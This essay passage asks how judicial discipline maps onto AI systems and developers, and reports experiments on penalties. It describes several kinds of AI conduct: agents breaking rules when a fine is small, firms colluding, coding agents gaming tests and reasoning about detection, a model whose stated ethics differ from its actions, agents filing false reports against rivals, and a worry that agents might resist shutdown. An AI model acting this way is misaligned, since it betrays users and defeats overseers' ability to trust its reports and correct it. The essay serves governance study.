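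Discipline also expresses reproach, and many people may want something similar for AI, according to *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025). Among the legal scholars it reviews, Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing an AI system could express condemnation and discourage others from developing similar products, but conclude that the drawbacks are too great. Others warn that companies could shift blame for their own decisions onto a punishable AI. A company is a more suitable target for reproach because its staff can understand the criticism and act on it.

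Deterrence is the most disputed purpose. A fine or a prison sentence deters people who value money and freedom, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not value either by default. An agent made to care about its own money might put it ahead of its user's, and one made to care about its freedom might resist being shut down.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that a penalty can deter an agent without frightening it or causing it pain. If the agent behaves in ways that tend to bring about a goal, a penalty that interferes with that goal can change its behaviour. On this view, experiments can test whether a penalty deters an AI system. Deterrence is also distinct from retraining because it changes a system's behaviour through a penalty in its instructions or surroundings, without altering the model's weights.

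### What experiments with penalties have found

A penalty can make conduct worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. A state rule required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34 percent of the time. Compliance returned to 100 percent when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The $2,400 fine equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it saved money on average unless an audit was certain. The researchers compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected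 their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Five of the 12 models complied every time, with or without the small fine.

Evidence of enforcement, by contrast, made some models comply more often. With a neutrally worded rule and the small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent when it also learned that another company had been fined. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the percentages are rough. The fines also fell on the company, so the experiment shows how models respond to costs for their user, not to penalties of their own.

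Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, penalized the agents directly, using steps much like those of judicial discipline. Two AI-run firms sold two products over many rounds, and each tried to maximize its profit. Left alone, the firms often divided the market, with each dominating one product. The researchers ran 90 simulated markets with no rule, 90 with a written ban on collusion, and 90 with graded penalties:

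1. A warning, with no cost.
2. Fines that rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit.
3. Suspension from the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

A firm could reduce its fines with credits earned by returning to competitive behaviour. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of markets with no rule, 44 percent of those with the written ban and 5.6 percent of those with the graded penalties. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It blocked another 244 proposed suspensions because the suspect behaviour had not lasted long enough.

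The design rests on a simple condition. Penalties should deter collusion if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ profit from colluding

If collusion earns a firm an extra $100 a round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty must cost the firm at least $400 to deter it. Gemini's response to the small fine is consistent with this.

The fall in collusion is large, but the firms may have learned to avoid the measured signs, because the detector and the researchers' measure of collusion were both based on market concentration and specialization. The firms under graded penalties also received a notice every round with guidance on recovering their standing, so the main comparison cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

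Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested how being watched affects AI models. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. A model cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code to pass the contradictory one. In 600 attempts, two Claude models never cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 86 percent of the time, Qwen3.7-Plus 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 65 percent.

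In half the attempts, the prompt warned that a human auditor would review every change. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 75 percent of these attempts and 97 percent of the others. The warning made no clear difference to Qwen or DeepSeek, and the overall effect did not meet the preregistered threshold. The researchers later added two models. Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95 to 43 percent with the warning, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every attempt.

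Among the three models that cheated, a threat of shutdown left the cheating rate almost unchanged, at 67 percent compared with 68 percent without it. The threat was meant to pressure the agents to succeed, not to penalize cheating, so this result is weak evidence about deterrence. The most effective measure was a clearer rule. After the researchers added a sentence explaining that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that agents should report the conflict, no model cheated in 280 further attempts. In the matching original attempts, the five models that had cheated did so 88 percent of the time.

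Other results are mixed. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish others who contributed little to a common fund. Such punishment sustains cooperation among people, but it did not increase cooperation among the agents at any model size tested. *Law in Silico* (2025) reports that simulated crime falls as the expected punishment rises, but its models were playing human offenders, so the result mainly shows what they have learned about people.

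Penalties therefore change some models' conduct under some conditions, but nobody can yet predict which models or conditions. Measures that work even if the model does not respond are safer. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a series of sanctions for databases that AI agents maintain together, moving from warnings to limits on how fast an agent can act, then to loss of privileges and a ban. Each step after the warning contains the damage even if it does not deter the agent. At higher levels, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can fix the fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly proposes narrowing what an agent may do in proportion to its breach and restoring its standing after a remedy. It acknowledges that the effect of other agents' disapproval on later conduct is unknown.

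### The judicial factors applied to AI

Most of the factors that courts consider apply to a company with little change. Applying them to a model is harder.

| Factor | For the model | For the developer or deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Needs changing: measure how often the fault occurs | Carries over: did the fault continue after the company knew? |
| State of mind | Fails as a measure of blame, but helps to find the cause | Carries over |
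| Official capacity | Needs changing: consider where people use the system and how far they rely on it | Carries over in the same changed form |
| Acknowledgement | Fails | Carries over if outsiders can check the promised change |
| Prior record | Needs changing: follow the fault from version to version | Carries over |
| Cooperation | Needs changing: ask whether people can inspect what the system did | Carries over |
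| Harm | Carries over, with attention to scale | Carries over |

**Pattern.** A judge who insults ten litigants has had nine chances to stop, but one fault can make thousands of copies of a model repeat the same mistake within minutes. If a regulator counted each bad reply as a violation, as West Virginia's court counts each breach by a judge, the total would mostly reflect how heavily the system was used. A single bad reply may also be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The useful figures are how often the fault appears in a fair sample of requests and how long the company left it in place after learning of it, and only the second resembles a judge's pattern of misconduct.

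**State of mind.** Courts treat a judge who knowingly breaks a rule as harder to correct than a careless one. This inference fails for the agents in Ozer and Nti's experiment, because a clearer instruction was enough to stop them from cheating. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the conflict in 97 percent of the 467 cheating attempts, and in about a third they described the approach as a hack or as cheating.

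Deception still justifies a heavier response, because it makes tests and reports less reliable. Washington's court had a similar reason to remove Ruzumna, whose word it could no longer trust. A company's intent and knowledge matter as usual, so a developer that slants a model on purpose deserves a heavier sanction than one that overlooks a slant in the training data.

**Official capacity.** A model has no private life, but it works in very different settings. A political slant matters more in a government benefits service, where people cannot easily go elsewhere, than in a fiction-writing tool. It also matters more in an answer to an ordinary question than in one a researcher obtained by forbidding the model to hedge.

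**Harm.** Courts often look for serious harm to a few identifiable people, such as the defendant left in jail by failures in Flood's court. An AI fault may do a very small harm to each of a million people. Adding up these harms is reasonable, but the total should not hide whether anyone suffered a serious loss.

**Acknowledgement and cooperation.** A model's apology is weak evidence of change, because the model can apologize whenever a user asks and the next conversation begins with the same weights. A model's statements about its own conduct can also be a poor guide to its behavior. When Ozer and Nti presented the models with 200 workplace dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the improper shortcut, but it later cheated on most of the programming tasks.

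Disclosure is more useful than apology because it lets people find the fault. Kimi K3 cheated in 69 percent of attempts but clearly explained the conflict in 84 percent of those. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it. A system can also reason about oversight without behaving better. With the auditor warning, detection came up in DeepSeek's reasoning in 53 percent of cheating attempts, up from 18 percent, but DeepSeek cheated about as often.

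A new test with requests the model did not see in training is the best substitute for its remorse. A company's admission is worth more than a model's, because the company can change how it works. When OpenAI called its release of the sycophantic GPT-4o a mistake, it also identified a missing test, and outsiders can ask whether it has added that test. A company cooperates by giving investigators its logs and access to the system.

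A judge's disciplinary record stays with the judge, but a new version of a model is only partly the same as the last one. If each release began with a clean record, a developer could escape its history by changing a version number, but a permanent record would count against a model even after training had removed the fault.

One solution is to attach the record to the fault. The developer would list known faults, each with a test that detects it, and run every test on each new version. A fault that came back after a promised fix would justify a heavier response against the company, just as the earlier reprimand counted against Judge Eiler. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) has a simple formal version in which the penalty grows with a count of past violations, and the count can shrink over time.

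Some experimental evidence supports keeping a record. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated groups of agents that competed as advertisers, chatbots or fishing companies. Half the agents in each group were prone to breaking the rules. Agents could report each other, and removal was the only sanction. When any report led to removal, bad agents trained on unrelated harmful material filed false reports against their competitors. In two of the three settings, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

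The researchers then gave each agent a reliability score, which determined how much its reports counted:

(2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + penalty points)

With the penalty factor set to 3, an agent's first false report adds 3 penalty points, the second 6 and the third 9. The score of an agent that files only false reports falls from 0.67 to 0.33, then 0.17, then 0.10. This was the best or second-best of the five rules tested in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. A harsher rule, which removed an agent after one false report, did better against openly abusive agents but also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The result favours escalation over a single severe penalty, but the agents in the simulation could not return under new names.

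### The case against the comparison

The strongest reason to reject the whole comparison is that an AI model is a product. When a car's brakes fail, remorse and past conduct are irrelevant. The manufacturer repairs or recalls the car, and the courts decide what the manufacturer owes to anyone who was hurt. On this view, terms such as "reprimand" add nothing to AI governance, and talk of a model's misconduct may help companies by drawing attention away from the people who built it.

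Much of this is right. It explains why remorse and blame fail for a model, and why sanctions belong with companies. But repair and recall also need a rule of proportion. A manufacturer should recall cars for failing brakes, but not for a misprinted manual. The EU's AI Act requires the same judgment for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. If a developer does not correct certain formal breaches, national authorities must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to restrict, recall or withdraw the system, as quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026). That passage does not explain how to decide what is proportionate. Courts that discipline judges have had to decide this for decades, so their questions about harm, repetition and earlier warnings are a reasonable place to start.

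Many rules of judicial discipline exist to protect the judge, and these should not carry over to measures that a company takes with its own model. Confidential letters, a demanding standard of proof and the presumption that judges heed court orders all reflect what the judge stands to lose and the need for independent courts. A model has no career to protect, and a developer can change the model's instructions on slight evidence without treating it unfairly. The protections regain some of their purpose when a government acts against a company, which does have something to lose and should have a chance to answer.

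### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a rule that its assistant must treat matching political requests alike. A tester writes 500 pairs of requests, such as speeches for and against the same immigration bill. The assistant declines 30 requests (6 percent) from one side and 10 (2 percent) from the other.

The tester should first check whether the gap is real. If the two sets are treated as separate samples, the true gap is probably between 1.6 and 6.4 percentage points. With only 50 pairs, the same rates would mean three refusals in one set and one in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance and would justify only more testing. People from both political sides should also check that the paired requests match.

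Scale can make the same gap look alarming or trivial. If each side sends 100,000 such requests a day, one side receives 4,000 more refusals. Most of those users could probably reword the request and get an answer, so the harm to each is small, but the assistant is still three times as likely to refuse that side's requests.

| Measure | Evidence that would justify it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
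| Disclosure | The gap appears again with new pairs | The developer's reputation suffers, and the disfavoured side still faces extra refusals until a fix arrives |
| Correction of instructions or filters | The extra refusals share a cause outside the model's weights | The developer pays a little, and businesses with their own instructions may have to change them |
| Retraining | The gap remains when the tester removes the instructions, or returns when users reword their requests | The developer pays for computing and delay, and all users may lose some quality |
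| Restriction of political requests | Quicker fixes have failed and the stakes are high, for example just before an election | Users on both sides lose help, including those the assistant served well |
| Withdrawal | The fault is grave and nobody can confine it, for example if the assistant gives one side false voting dates throughout its answers | All users and dependent businesses lose the service, and the developer loses revenue |

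Suppose 24 of the 30 refusals came from a safety filter that mistook a common phrase about immigration for hate speech. The developer should disclose the gap and correct the filter. Retraining would be slower and could damage other parts of the system's behavior. Suppose the assistant then declines 12 requests from one side and 10 from the other in a new test with 500 different pairs. This is encouraging, but 500 pairs are too few to rule out a remaining gap of about two points. A test with 5,000 pairs would reduce the margin of error to about 0.6 points.

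The developer could also close the gap by declining 6 percent of requests from both sides. That would satisfy an equal treatment rule but leave the first group no better off and the second worse off. A test of the correction should therefore also measure the overall refusal rate.

These facts would not justify withdrawing the assistant. Withdrawal would deprive everyone of it because of a fault that affects about one in 25 political requests from one side, and the developer would still have responsibilities afterward. *AI Debris* (2026) recommends formally assigning responsibility for the risks that remain after a system is withdrawn and for repairs such as restoring data and retraining staff.

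Now suppose the developer's records show that it found the gap six months earlier and released the assistant without telling anyone. The filter still needs the same correction, because the fault is the same. But a government customer could now reasonably end its contract, and the next customer would have good reason to ask for an independent test before accepting the developer's claim that it fixed the problem.
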